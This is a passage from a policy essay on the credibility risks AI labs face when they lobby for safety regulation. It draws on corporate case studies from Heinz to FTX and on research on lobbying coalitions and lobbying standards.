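The treaty fared better than DuPont's reputation. Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 agreement "a partial, and in many ways unsatisfactory solution", but governments strengthened it in 1990 and again later, and the ozone layer has begun to heal. An INSEAD business school case (2026) credits DuPont's 1988 decision with speeding up the change, but also includes a question for students about why the company didn't act in the early 1970s.

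Smith agrees with Maxwell and Briscoe that DuPont acted in its own interest, but they differ on how it treated its allies. Smith says it abandoned the Alliance, whose other members felt betrayed. Maxwell and Briscoe say it waited for the Alliance to change position before announcing its own change, and tried to persuade other producers to follow. They interviewed DuPont officials, who would naturally remember the company's conduct favorably. Smith relied on a Harvard case study and the company's reports for much of her chronology, so neither account is conclusive.

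### Insurers who shared control

In 1988 California's insurers lost a bitter referendum campaign to consumer advocates, and the state began regulating their prices. Nader (2023) writes in *Insurers Can Be Sentinels for Health and Safety* that some executives then wanted to look better to their customers. In 1989 they joined several consumer leaders to found Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which lobbies for safer cars and roads.

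Insurers wanted fewer crashes because crashes cost them money. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that former opponents were jointly asking for mandatory safety features and a return to a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which the insurers hoped would help control their rising costs.

The companies supplied the money but gave up sole control over how to use it. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety describes a board with equal numbers of insurance organizations and consumer groups. Each member has one vote on the annual program, according to The Auto Channel (2009), and each side has a co-chair. Insurers that wanted the group to campaign for something that helped only them, such as limits on what crash victims can recover in court, would need votes from consumer groups.

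This arrangement has lasted. Congress required front airbags in new cars in 1991, as Advocates had urged, though it abolished the national speed limit four years later. The group's president, Catherine Chase, was still testifying to Congress in 2020. Her testimony on self-driving vehicles, *Autonomous Vehicles* (Chase, 2020), called the makeup of the group's board unique. Nader, who has fought insurance companies for decades, says the group has had an "outsized impact" on safety.

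Nader's praise is a little less independent than it looks, because Joan Claybrook, the consumer co-chair in 2009, had run Public Citizen, which he founded. Most descriptions of Advocates also come from the group itself or its allies, and nobody seems to have measured how much its unusual board helped pass the laws it backed.

Insurers had an easier task than an AI lab has. They asked the government to regulate carmakers and drivers, not themselves, so no rule that Advocates won could have cost them much. People also trust the coalition rather than the insurers, and probably few drivers think better of their own insurer because of it. But the case shows that a company can fund advocacy without appearing to control it, provided that its usual critics have enough votes to block the group's decisions. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action is different, because Anthropic restricted how the group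 could use the money but did not publicly share control of the group with the company's critics.

### Philip Morris and the health charities

In 1996 the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes, and Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued. They won in the Supreme Court in March 2000. Soon afterwards Philip Morris began telling the public that it wanted FDA regulation.

Philip Morris's reasons for supporting regulation are unusually well documented, because a 1998 legal settlement with 46 states required the tobacco industry to publish its internal files. *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) analyzed about 3,000 relevant documents from those files and concluded that the company mainly wanted to repair its poor image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. A poll the company commissioned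 in March 2001 found that its unfavorable rating fell from 50% to 35% among people who learned that it supported regulation.

Philip Morris also ran 12 focus groups to find out which explanation for its support of regulation people would believe. Participants found business reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits or getting milder rules, more plausible than moral ones. The company then decided to say that it wanted stability, predictability and informed adult customers. It expected the Republican Congress of 2001 to write milder rules than a later Democratic one, so it preferred to act early.

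Philip Morris's law firm wrote model bills, and the company's lobbyists gave bill language to members of Congress. When its chief lobbyist learned that one senator's draft would repeal a federal limit on state tobacco laws, he told the senator's staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill it. A senior vice-president said publicly that the company had "significant problems" with a House bill and did not back it, while the company's public relations firm appears to have drafted talking points, a letter to colleagues and an op-ed for that bill's sponsor.

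One of the company's lawyers told a congressman that opposition from its rivals would stop people from seeing the effort as "pro-tobacco". Rivals' hostility to a lab's bill therefore doesn't prove that the lab is sincere.

Philip Morris did not get most of what it had wanted in 2001. The 2009 law looks quite different from the company's original position:

| What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | What Congress passed in 2009 |
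| --- | --- |
| Text-only warnings on 25% of the pack | Warnings with pictures on half of the front and back |
| Freedom to call cigarettes "light" | A ban on the word |
| No FDA power to remove nicotine entirely | No such power, though the FDA may reduce nicotine |
| Continued federal limits on state rules | States may regulate advertising and sales, but not the product itself |
| Approval of "reduced risk" products based on benefits to individual smokers | Approval based on the health of the whole population |

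The company endorsed the law anyway, with some reservations about free speech. McDaniel and Malone had suspected that it supported a similar bill in 2004 because it knew the bill would fail. Its support for a law that passed counts against that suspicion.

The critics had a better argument about the long run. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) argued that even a perfect law would help Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo and Philip Morris led the market. The law exempted products already on sale in February 2007 from the approval that new ones would need. It also gave the industry three nonvoting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. Glantz and colleagues warned that being "FDA regulated" could help the industry rehabilitate its image and products. The law forbids advertising that could make consumers think the FDA endorses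 a product, but they thought free-speech rights might protect a plain statement that the FDA regulates it. In Philip Morris's own polling, 63% of Americans agreed that FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe.

The law's supporters included the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and the national cancer, heart and lung charities, which thought that only a compromise could pass. But Ruth Malone, in a university article, UCSF (2005), urged caution about any bill "palatable to the world's largest tobacco company."

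Philip Morris had hoped for such a split when it planned Project Sunrise, a long campaign, in 1996. The plan included dividing its opponents by working with some of them. PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing for FDA Regulation* said the FDA campaign was fracturing the tobacco-control movement just as planned. But the plan doesn't prove that Philip Morris caused the split, since people who share a goal often disagree about how much to settle for.

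The charities endorsed the bill but not the company. After a Philip Morris executive said that the company had "partnered" with them in 2004, they sent a letter demanding that it stop. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that Philip Morris and other cigarette companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public, and an appeals court upheld the decision three weeks before Congress passed the FDA law. McDaniel and Malone later described the company's broader effort as a "failed search for corporate social value" in *The Big Why* (2012).

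Other cigarette companies sued over the picture warnings, and a court struck down the first set in 2012. The FDA issued new ones in 2020, but *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* reports that further lawsuits were still delaying them at the end of 2022.

### Facebook's advertisements for regulation

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in the Washington Post in March 2019 that the internet needed new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy, and moving personal data between services. Facebook had spent the previous year apologizing because Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on up to 87 million of its users. That July the Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion over privacy violations.

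Facebook then advertised heavily for "updated internet regulations", pointing out that Congress had last passed comprehensive rules in 1996. In March 2021 Zuckerberg gave Congress a more specific proposal about Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. He suggested that large platforms should keep this protection only if they had adequate systems for finding and removing illegal content.

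Facebook already had such systems and employed thousands of people to run them, while a smaller competitor would have had to build them. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, warned that weakening it would strengthen Facebook's dominance. Zuckerberg's best answer was that he wanted the standard to depend on platform size. His request for data portability also deserves some credit, because it would have helped users leave Facebook.

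When Zuckerberg visited Brussels in February 2020 with a paper on content rules, Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible, said the proposed rules would require too little of Facebook. The European Union later passed the Digital Services Act, which makes the largest platforms assess the risks they create and pay for independent audits. By the end of 2021, Congress had passed none of the changes Zuckerberg had described.

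Facebook seems to have given up nothing in advance, and no major consumer or privacy group joined its campaign. In May 2020 the Washington Post reported that it was also helping to launch American Edge, an advocacy group that argued against tighter regulation of American technology companies.

In autumn 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked thousands of pages of the company's internal documents. Some described research in which teenage girls said Instagram, which Facebook owns, made them feel worse about their bodies. The company replied that the press had misrepresented the research, which also found benefits for many teenagers. But Facebook had kept the research private while running advertisements that asked for regulation, and those advertisements now looked like a way to change the subject.

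### FTX and its bill

Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges. In 2022 he became the industry's best-known supporter of the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, a bill by Democratic Senator Debbie Stabenow and Republican Senator John Boozman. It would have put much of the crypto market under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures contracts on goods such as oil and wheat.

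Bankman-Fried supported a bill that would have given FTX a federal stamp of approval and a regulator that many in the industry considered friendlier than the Securities and Exchange Commission. Other crypto companies feared that the rules would suit large exchanges but be impossible for trading software that no company controls to follow. The Block's *Senators moving forward with SBF-backed bill after FTX collapse* notes that his support for the bill caused friction with them.

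Fortune (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried helped to shape the bill and met the CFTC's chairman, Rostin Behnam, ten times about a separate application. Bankman-Fried estimated that he had spent "tens of thousands" of hours with the commission, which would be at least ten years of full-time work. According to CoinDesk's *The 'SBF Bill'* (2022), he also gave $5.2 million to support Joe Biden's presidential campaign and another $40 million mainly to help Democrats in the 2022 midterms. Many of the people in Washington who took him seriously had therefore benefited from his money.

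FTX collapsed in November 2022 because it had secretly let Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, use its customers' deposits. Minutes after the first news, one industry executive called the bill "dead, dead, dead, dead" in The Block's *Bankman-Fried's priority crypto bill 'dead' after FTX sells to Binance*. A few days later, a Vox reporter asked Bankman-Fried whether his talk of good regulation had been public relations, and he agreed that it was "just PR." A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

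Yet the bill was arguably aimed at this kind of fraud. The Senate Agriculture Committee's *Rhetoric vs. Reality* claimed that the bill would have prohibited FTX's misconduct, and Behnam told senators that it could have restrained FTX and Alameda, according to Blockworks' *SBF-Backed Crypto Bill Could Have Prevented FTX Catastrophe, CFTC Chair Says*. The committee and Behnam both had a stake in the bill, and FTX's main exchange was in the Bahamas, where an American regulator would have had less power. But LedgerX, a small FTX subsidiary that the CFTC already supervised, kept its customers' money safe.

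Stabenow and Boozman promised to keep working on the bill, but the Congress ended without passing it. Experts said in Roll Call's *As FTX burned, lawmakers said to be dithering over regulator* (2022) that Bankman-Fried's prominence may have tainted several crypto proposals. His support delayed the policy by years but did not end it. In July 2025 the House passed a different bill, the CLARITY Act, that would also give the CFTC the main authority over such markets.

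### What separates the six

All six companies expected to benefit, so self-interest doesn't explain why some kept more credibility than others. Heinz kept the most, even though its interest in banning benzoate was unusually obvious. Philip Morris's focus groups suggest that people expect companies to have business reasons and are more suspicious of moral ones. A lab that admits how a rule would help it may therefore lose less credibility than it fears.

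How a company handled its own product is a much better guide to whether it kept its credibility. Heinz stopped using preservatives while it was asking the government to restrict them. DuPont promised to leave the CFC business and eventually did. Philip Morris kept selling cigarettes and lobbied to protect their taste and nicotine. FTX was violating the principle that the bill it favored was supposed to enforce.

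But Heinz and DuPont were partly lucky, because each could replace a harmful or suspect product with a more profitable one. Philip Morris had no safe cigarette to sell. An AI lab is somewhere in between. It has no risk-free model to switch to, but it can test each model and delay or cancel its release.

A company's credibility also depended on who vouched for it, and especially on whether they could have embarrassed it. The Bittings might have found that ketchup couldn't be made without preservatives. The ozone panel could have published findings that DuPont disliked, and the consumer groups on the board of Advocates could outvote an insurer. By contrast, the charities disowned Philip Morris, and many of Bankman-Fried's friends in Washington had received his money.

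Unlike the other two companies that kept their credibility, DuPont gave up little before the treaty. People mostly judged it by what it did afterwards. Perhaps that's why its reputation is the most mixed of the three.

A company's credibility also doesn't always determine whether the rule it asks for passes. Heinz never got the ban it wanted, while Philip Morris got a law without gaining much trust. The tobacco bill didn't depend on the company's reputation because it had strong supporters who disliked the company. The crypto bill was much more closely tied to one man. An AI safety bill is probably safer if a lab is its least important supporter.

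Six cases can't prove any of this, particularly cases chosen because their outcomes are well known. The sample leaves out companies that asked for a rule, got it and attracted no attention. Other cases fit the pattern less well. The carmakers that sided with California in 2019 accepted stricter standards and still faced an investigation, and the US Climate Action Partnership included respected environmental groups but failed to get a law.

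The surviving evidence is also uneven. Courts forced Philip Morris to open its files, an employee leaked Facebook's, and prosecutors seized FTX's. Historians of DuPont have relied more on interviews and published reports, and we know Heinz's private reasoning largely through his biographers. If we had the same kind of documents for all six companies, the gap between the two groups might look smaller.

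| Case | What it asked for | What it stood to gain | What it gave up first | Who vouched for it | Rule | Reputation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heinz, 1905 onward | A food safety law, then a ban on benzoate | An advantage over cheaper ketchup | Preservatives in its own ketchup | Wiley and the Bittings | Law passed, no ban | Strong and lasting |
| DuPont, 1986 onward | International CFC limits, then a phase-out | A market for costlier substitutes | Very little | EPA and some environmentalists, cautiously | Treaty passed and grew stricter | Praised, then mixed |
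| Car insurers, 1989 onward | Safer cars and roads | Fewer claims to pay | Half the votes in the group they funded | Consumer groups | Airbags required, speed limit lost | Good for the group, unclear for insurers |
| Philip Morris, 2000 onward | "Reasonable" FDA regulation | A better image and some legal protection | Almost nothing | Charities backed the bill but not the company | Law passed in 2009, stricter than it first wanted | Still poor |
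| Facebook, 2019 onward | New rules on content, privacy, elections and data | Rules that it could meet more easily than smaller rivals | Nothing significant | No major independent group | Not passed by Congress, stricter rules in Europe | Worse after the 2021 leak |
| FTX, 2022 | CFTC oversight of crypto | Official approval and a friendlier regulator | Nothing, and it was misusing deposits | Politicians, many of whom had benefited from his money | Bill died, similar idea returned | Destroyed |

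## What can a lab do to lower the risk, and at what cost?

A lab that wants AI laws can choose how it advocates for them, though it can't stop a president from insulting it or an investor from funding its opponents. Kingsley and colleagues break the choice into three parts: how visibly to act, how broad a coalition to join, and which officials to target.

Their advice depends on why opponents object. A company whose opponents mainly worry about costs should work quietly alongside its suppliers and customers. If its opponents are ideological, it should appeal to the public and look for allies outside business. If there is also little competition for power among politicians, the company needs all of these methods at once, which costs the most.

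Kingsley and colleagues illustrate this advice but don't test it. They studied 597 foreign investments in emerging telephone markets in the 1990s. About 40% relied on business partners such as banks, and 19% on costlier outside support such as investment treaties, but the researchers didn't compare how well the two groups did. Hadani and Schuler (2025), in *But the Emperor has no clothes!*, tested Baron's broader idea that companies do better when they combine political and market strategy. Across more than 2,200 American companies between 1998 and 2018, they found no clear financial gain, and many combinations were associated with lower market value.

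A lab also wants a law that covers its rivals, whereas the phone company wanted a license for itself. The framework is a good way to sort a lab's choices, but not to decide which to make.

### How visibly to act

A lab can try to influence legislation quietly, through methods such as private lobbying, position papers and commissioned research. Public methods, such as testimony, advertising, press conferences and campaign contributions, cost more and put the company's reputation at greater risk. In Massachusetts, for example, OpenAI wrote to the legislators negotiating the final bill, while Anthropic praised the bill publicly and paid for a poll.

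Bonardi, Hillman and Keim, in *The Attractiveness of Political Markets* (2005), argued that companies have an advantage on issues that don't come up in elections, because few rivals get involved in an obscure rule. Once candidates and reporters take up the issue, it becomes easy to learn about and more groups join in.

By that reasoning, a lab would benefit if AI safety got little public attention, but opponents of regulation would benefit at least as much. Large majorities of voters want safety rules, which helps a bill only if legislators think voters are watching. A lab can also hardly warn of a catastrophe without drawing attention to it.

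The worst combination is to campaign loudly for strong rules while circulating weaker ones in private, as Anthropic found in October 2026. Quiet lobbying is much safer for a lab if the rules it proposes in private are as strict as those it supports in public.

### How broad a coalition to join

A lab's natural business allies are cloud providers, chipmakers and corporate customers. A broader coalition might include unions, insurers, churches or child safety groups. Political scientists have studied whether such unlikely alliances get better results.

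Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) examined groups that lobbied for poor Americans before the 1996 welfare reform. She argued that these groups made up for a lack of money by working with very different partners. Such a coalition can reach more legislators, and because it is hard to hold together, its existence suggests that a proposal has wide appeal.

Geoff Lorenz studied over 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014, and explains the results in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. Committee chairs, who decide which bills get attention, favored bills whose supporters came from many industries and causes. Larger coalitions did no better than small ones, and tended to do worse. The link between supporters' contributions through political action committees and a bill's progress was tiny and statistically indistinguishable from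 zero.

Anthropic's closest allies are AI safety groups such as Encode. By Lorenz's measure, adding an insurers' association or a nurses' union would diversify the coalition more than adding another safety group, which would only make it bigger.

Lorenz's results are correlations, and interest groups may prefer to back bills that already look likely to pass. His data also came from a nonprofit that tracked only about a fifth of bills and favored prominent ones.

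More diverse coalitions aren't always more successful at lobbying. Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, studied 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. On issues that attracted many lobbyists, more diverse coalitions were significantly more likely to get what they wanted. On issues that attracted few, they tended to be less successful. Junk argues that politicians care more about broad support when many groups are watching, and that outside pressure helps dissimilar partners cooperate. Without that pressure, the partners are mostly left with the difficulty of agreeing with one another.

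Junk measured attention from lobbyists, which AI gets plenty of even though it ranks low among voters' concerns. A broad coalition therefore makes sense for a major AI bill. A few specialists may do better on a technical question that few groups follow, such as how an evaluator should store a lab's confidential files.

Maraam Dwidar's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021) examines the detailed rules that federal agencies write after Congress passes a law. It uses plagiarism-detection software to find phrases shared between coalitions' written comments and the final text of nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. In the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), Dwidar distinguishes organizational diversity from bipartisanship. Sony working with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) would be organizationally diverse,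 while the ACLU working with the National Rifle Association would be bipartisan. Organizational diversity was associated with much greater influence, but bipartisanship and including businesses were not.

Shared wording is an imperfect measure, since a group might quote the agency's own draft back to it. Dwidar checked this by deleting such quotations from about 225 comments, and the scores barely changed. But the method doesn't distinguish important clauses from trivial ones.

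Dwidar also found that coalitions in general had more influence over rules that attracted less attention. This doesn't contradict Junk, who studied when diversity helps a coalition, not how easily any coalition can change a rule.

Dwidar's other study, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (2021), covered groups that represent women, people of color, Native nations and the poor. Working in a coalition did not by itself make their advocacy for their most disadvantaged members influential. Organizational diversity and money both predicted influence. Money hadn't mattered in her broader sample, so the evidence on resources is mixed.

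None of these studies covers AI, and none shows what happens when the richest member of a coalition is also the company the law would regulate. The US Climate Action Partnership was also diverse, but its bill failed in the Senate.

### Which officials to persuade

Kingsley and colleagues advise companies to concentrate on the officials who hold the swing vote. In August 2024 that was Governor Newsom, who could sign or veto SB 1047, and Amodei sent him his cautious letter about the bill. In Massachusetts, Democrats dominate both chambers, so party leaders matter more than individual legislators. By this standard, OpenAI's letter to the negotiators went to the right people.

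Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass, and a Senate bill will still need some Republican votes. Lorenz found that diverse coalitions mattered more in periods of divided government, when a bill has to satisfy a wider range of politicians. Large but uniform coalitions did not matter more in those periods, and neither did coalitions that gave heavily to campaigns. A Republican senator probably learns more from a police association's support for a safety bill than from Anthropic's.

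Companies can also seek support from the politicians above a regulator. *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* covers 183 American electric utilities from 1999 to 2010. When the number of groups opposing a utility before its regulator was one standard deviation above average, the company and its top managers gave 27% more to state politicians, or about $700 a month on top of an average of about $2,600. The increase was larger when the regulators were inexperienced or close to reappointment.

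The study shows how utilities behaved, but not whether the money worked. Any new AI regulator would be inexperienced at first, so labs may feel the same temptation. But a lab that had campaigned for a strong regulator would look very bad if it then asked politicians to restrain that regulator.

### Seven ways to lower the risk

| Option | What the lab gains | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support bills that bind itself most and exempt small firms | A better answer to the charge of regulatory capture | Stricter duties than some rivals face, and a gap in coverage |
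| Adopt the rule voluntarily first | Proof that the rule is workable, and some credibility | Delay and expense that rivals avoid |
| Publish lobbying positions and draft texts | No damaging difference for a leak to expose | Less room to bargain, and fewer confidential requests from legislators |
| Fund independent groups without control | Advocates who outlast the lab's own campaign | Money that may pay for criticism of the lab |
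| Work through an industry body | Less attention on one company | A position mild enough for every member |
| Keep ties with both parties | Access after power changes hands | Staff and allies who dislike one side or the other |
| Stay out of elections | Less risk of looking like part of a party | Allies who face hostile money with less help |

Exempting small firms has some experimental support. Menon and colleagues found that people turned against climate rules when they read that small companies would suffer most. An exemption won't satisfy a determined critic. SB 53 spared most start-ups, and Sacks attacked Anthropic anyway. The rules also wouldn't cover a dangerous model built by an exempt developer.

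Voluntary adoption is a costly signal, and it worked for Heinz. But officials may conclude that they don't need a law, which is the effect Yew and Judge described. A lab can reduce that danger by publishing what it learns. For example, Anthropic could run the Massachusetts evaluations on itself every 120 days for a year and report what they cost and how long they delayed each release. Legislators could then check OpenAI's warning about delays against that data instead of a comparison with car repairs.

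Nobody seems to have measured what happens to companies that publish their draft bills. The main argument for doing it is the damage from the October leak. Some congressional offices want confidential help and might go to a more discreet company if a lab published its drafts. A lab could compromise by publishing any draft it sends to more than one office. This would be easy for a lab whose private and public positions already match and hard for one whose positions don't, so it would also help show that a lab is consistent.

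A lab's funding can influence other groups even if the lab gives them no instructions. In *Teaming up with the Enemy*, Choi (2022) analyzed 903 public comments on American air pollution standards from 2010 to 2020. Some environmental groups had business ties, meaning that they listed corporate partners, took corporate money or sought such partnerships. Their comments put slightly more emphasis on research and technology, and slightly less on cutting emissions, than those of other environmental groups. Comments from groups with business ties were also statistically closest to the final amendments.

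Choi thinks companies use such partnerships to draw attention away from the strictest limits. But companies may instead choose groups that already prefer new technology. The results are also early and come from conference slides. A lab that pays safety groups should still expect people to ask whether the groups now go easier on it. Giving the lab's critics an equal vote, as the car insurers did with theirs, is a stronger safeguard than promising not to interfere.

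Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, mainly to share safety research and practices. It could help them agree on how to test a model for cyberattack skills, but it is unlikely to endorse anything like the Massachusetts bill, because its founders disagree about that bill.

The evidence for keeping ties with both parties is stronger for Congress than for agencies. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz estimated the political positions of 1,007 bills and found that moderate proposals advanced further than partisan ones. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a coalition when they take its mix of parties as a sign that it will win. Anthropic took a step toward ties with both parties by appointing Chris Liddell to its board. Hadani and Schuler found that hiring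 between companies and government, together with research spending, was one of the few combinations linked to a higher market value, though the increase was small.

Staying out of elections is the hardest of the seven to judge. The Monkey Cage's *Interest Groups and Strange Bedfellows* (2009) describes Matt Grossmann and Casey Dominguez's finding that interest groups' endorsements and donations divide them into two party camps. Their alliances on legislation divide less neatly, because groups can back the same policy for different reasons. A lab that gives money in elections therefore risks being placed in one camp and losing partners it needs for a bill.

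But a lab that stays out of elections leaves others to counter Leading the Future's spending. Lorenz found that contributions hardly mattered, but this is only partly reassuring because he studied money given to politicians, and legislators may fear a super PAC's attack ads much more than they value a donation. Anthropic tried to respond while staying out of the elections by restricting its gift to Public First Action, but headlines still described the company as a participant.

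### Standards for honest lobbying

Companies in other industries have rules, at least on paper, for keeping their lobbying in line with their public promises. A task force at the University of Michigan's Erb Institute released the Erb Principles for Corporate Political Responsibility in 2023. The four principles are legitimacy (having a proper basis for getting involved and respecting other people's political rights), accountability (matching political activity to stated values and commitments), responsibility (supporting the systems that business and society depend on), and transparency (being open about all of this). They are voluntary and broad, so a company can endorse them without changing much.

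The Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying is more demanding. Three investors, the Swedish pension fund AP7, BNP Paribas Asset Management and the Church of England Pensions Board, led its development and launched it in 2022. Its 14 indicators cover whether a company has committed to lobby in line with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, and whether its board oversees that commitment. Under the standard, the company should also regularly publish reviews of its own lobbying and that of its trade associations, and act when either conflicts with the goal.

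Shell did something similar in 2019, before the standard existed. It reviewed 19 trade associations and left one, American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, over disagreements about climate policy. It stayed in the American Petroleum Institute despite finding some differences there too, so a company that conducts a review may still remain in groups it partly disagrees with.

A version for AI would require a senior executive to compare each bill with the company's published framework. Anthropic could then hardly have circulated a draft that its chief executive hadn't read. Google would also have to explain how its position on a bill compares with that of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which it belongs.

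No AI lab appears to have publicly adopted either standard or been graded against one for its AI lobbying. InfluenceMap, a think tank, scores large technology companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, but on climate policy. The closest equivalent for AI is the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants strict rules, grades labs partly on their stance toward safety regulation. The index rewards a lab for supporting regulation but doesn't measure whether the lab's private drafts match its speeches.

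Copying the climate standard would also be difficult because governments have agreed on a temperature goal but have no equivalent for AI. A lab would have to be judged against its own promises, so one that promised little would pass easily. An AI standard would need to grade the strength of the promises as well as how well the lab's conduct matches them.

### Should labs advocate at all?

A lab can stay quiet and let others lead. Safety rules are far more popular than AI companies, and few people believe the companies propose rules to protect the public. A lab's endorsement also gives opponents something to attack besides the bill, and the tobacco law passed without a trusted company behind it.

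People who think labs should keep quiet about regulation would have to show that a bill does better without a lab's public support, which an experiment could test, and that other groups could replace the lab's money and technical knowledge. They would also have to show that silence protects a lab. It might have spared Anthropic the attack from Sacks, but the Pentagon dispute began with a contract term, and a lab that kept quiet about regulation could have had the same dispute. A lab that stays quiet in public but keeps lobbying in private also risks a leak.

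A lab can advocate regulation loudly and accept the backlash. Labs see the dangers of new models before anyone else, and if the worried ones say nothing, legislators will hear mostly from companies that want no rules. Anthropic has survived this approach so far, with little direct loss of sales and a good general reputation in both parties.

A lab that accepts the backlash isn't the only one harmed by it. Allies such as Bores get attacked too, and a bill can lose votes when people associate it with one company. Anthropic also came through 2026 partly because a judge blocked Hegseth's ban on contractors. Advocates of speaking up would have to show that a lab's campaign wins more votes than it loses. Meng and Rode estimate that the climate bill's opponents lobbied more effectively than its supporters, which is a reason to doubt that it does.

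A lab could let officials decide what to regulate, and supply facts when asked. The argument for this is that even an honest lab has a conflict of interest, so it will tend to favor rules it knows how to follow and will draw attention to the risks it has already studied.

People who argue that labs should stop lobbying have to explain where officials would get the facts they need. Outsiders can supply a lot of the science, as universities already do when agencies ask for comments. But nobody outside a lab knows what its unreleased models can do unless the lab or the law gives them access, and labs have influenced the laws that would require it. The argument also depends on every company staying out. The US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, so Congress can't simply forbid labs to lobby. If only the labs that want strict rules stopped, the remaining lobbying would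 mostly push for weak ones.

A single lab could partly withdraw from policy advocacy. It could still answer officials' questions and give government testers access to its models, but it would not draft bills or fund campaigns. Had Anthropic done this in 2024, it would have given up the amendments it won to SB 1047, though people still disagree about whether those amendments improved the bill.
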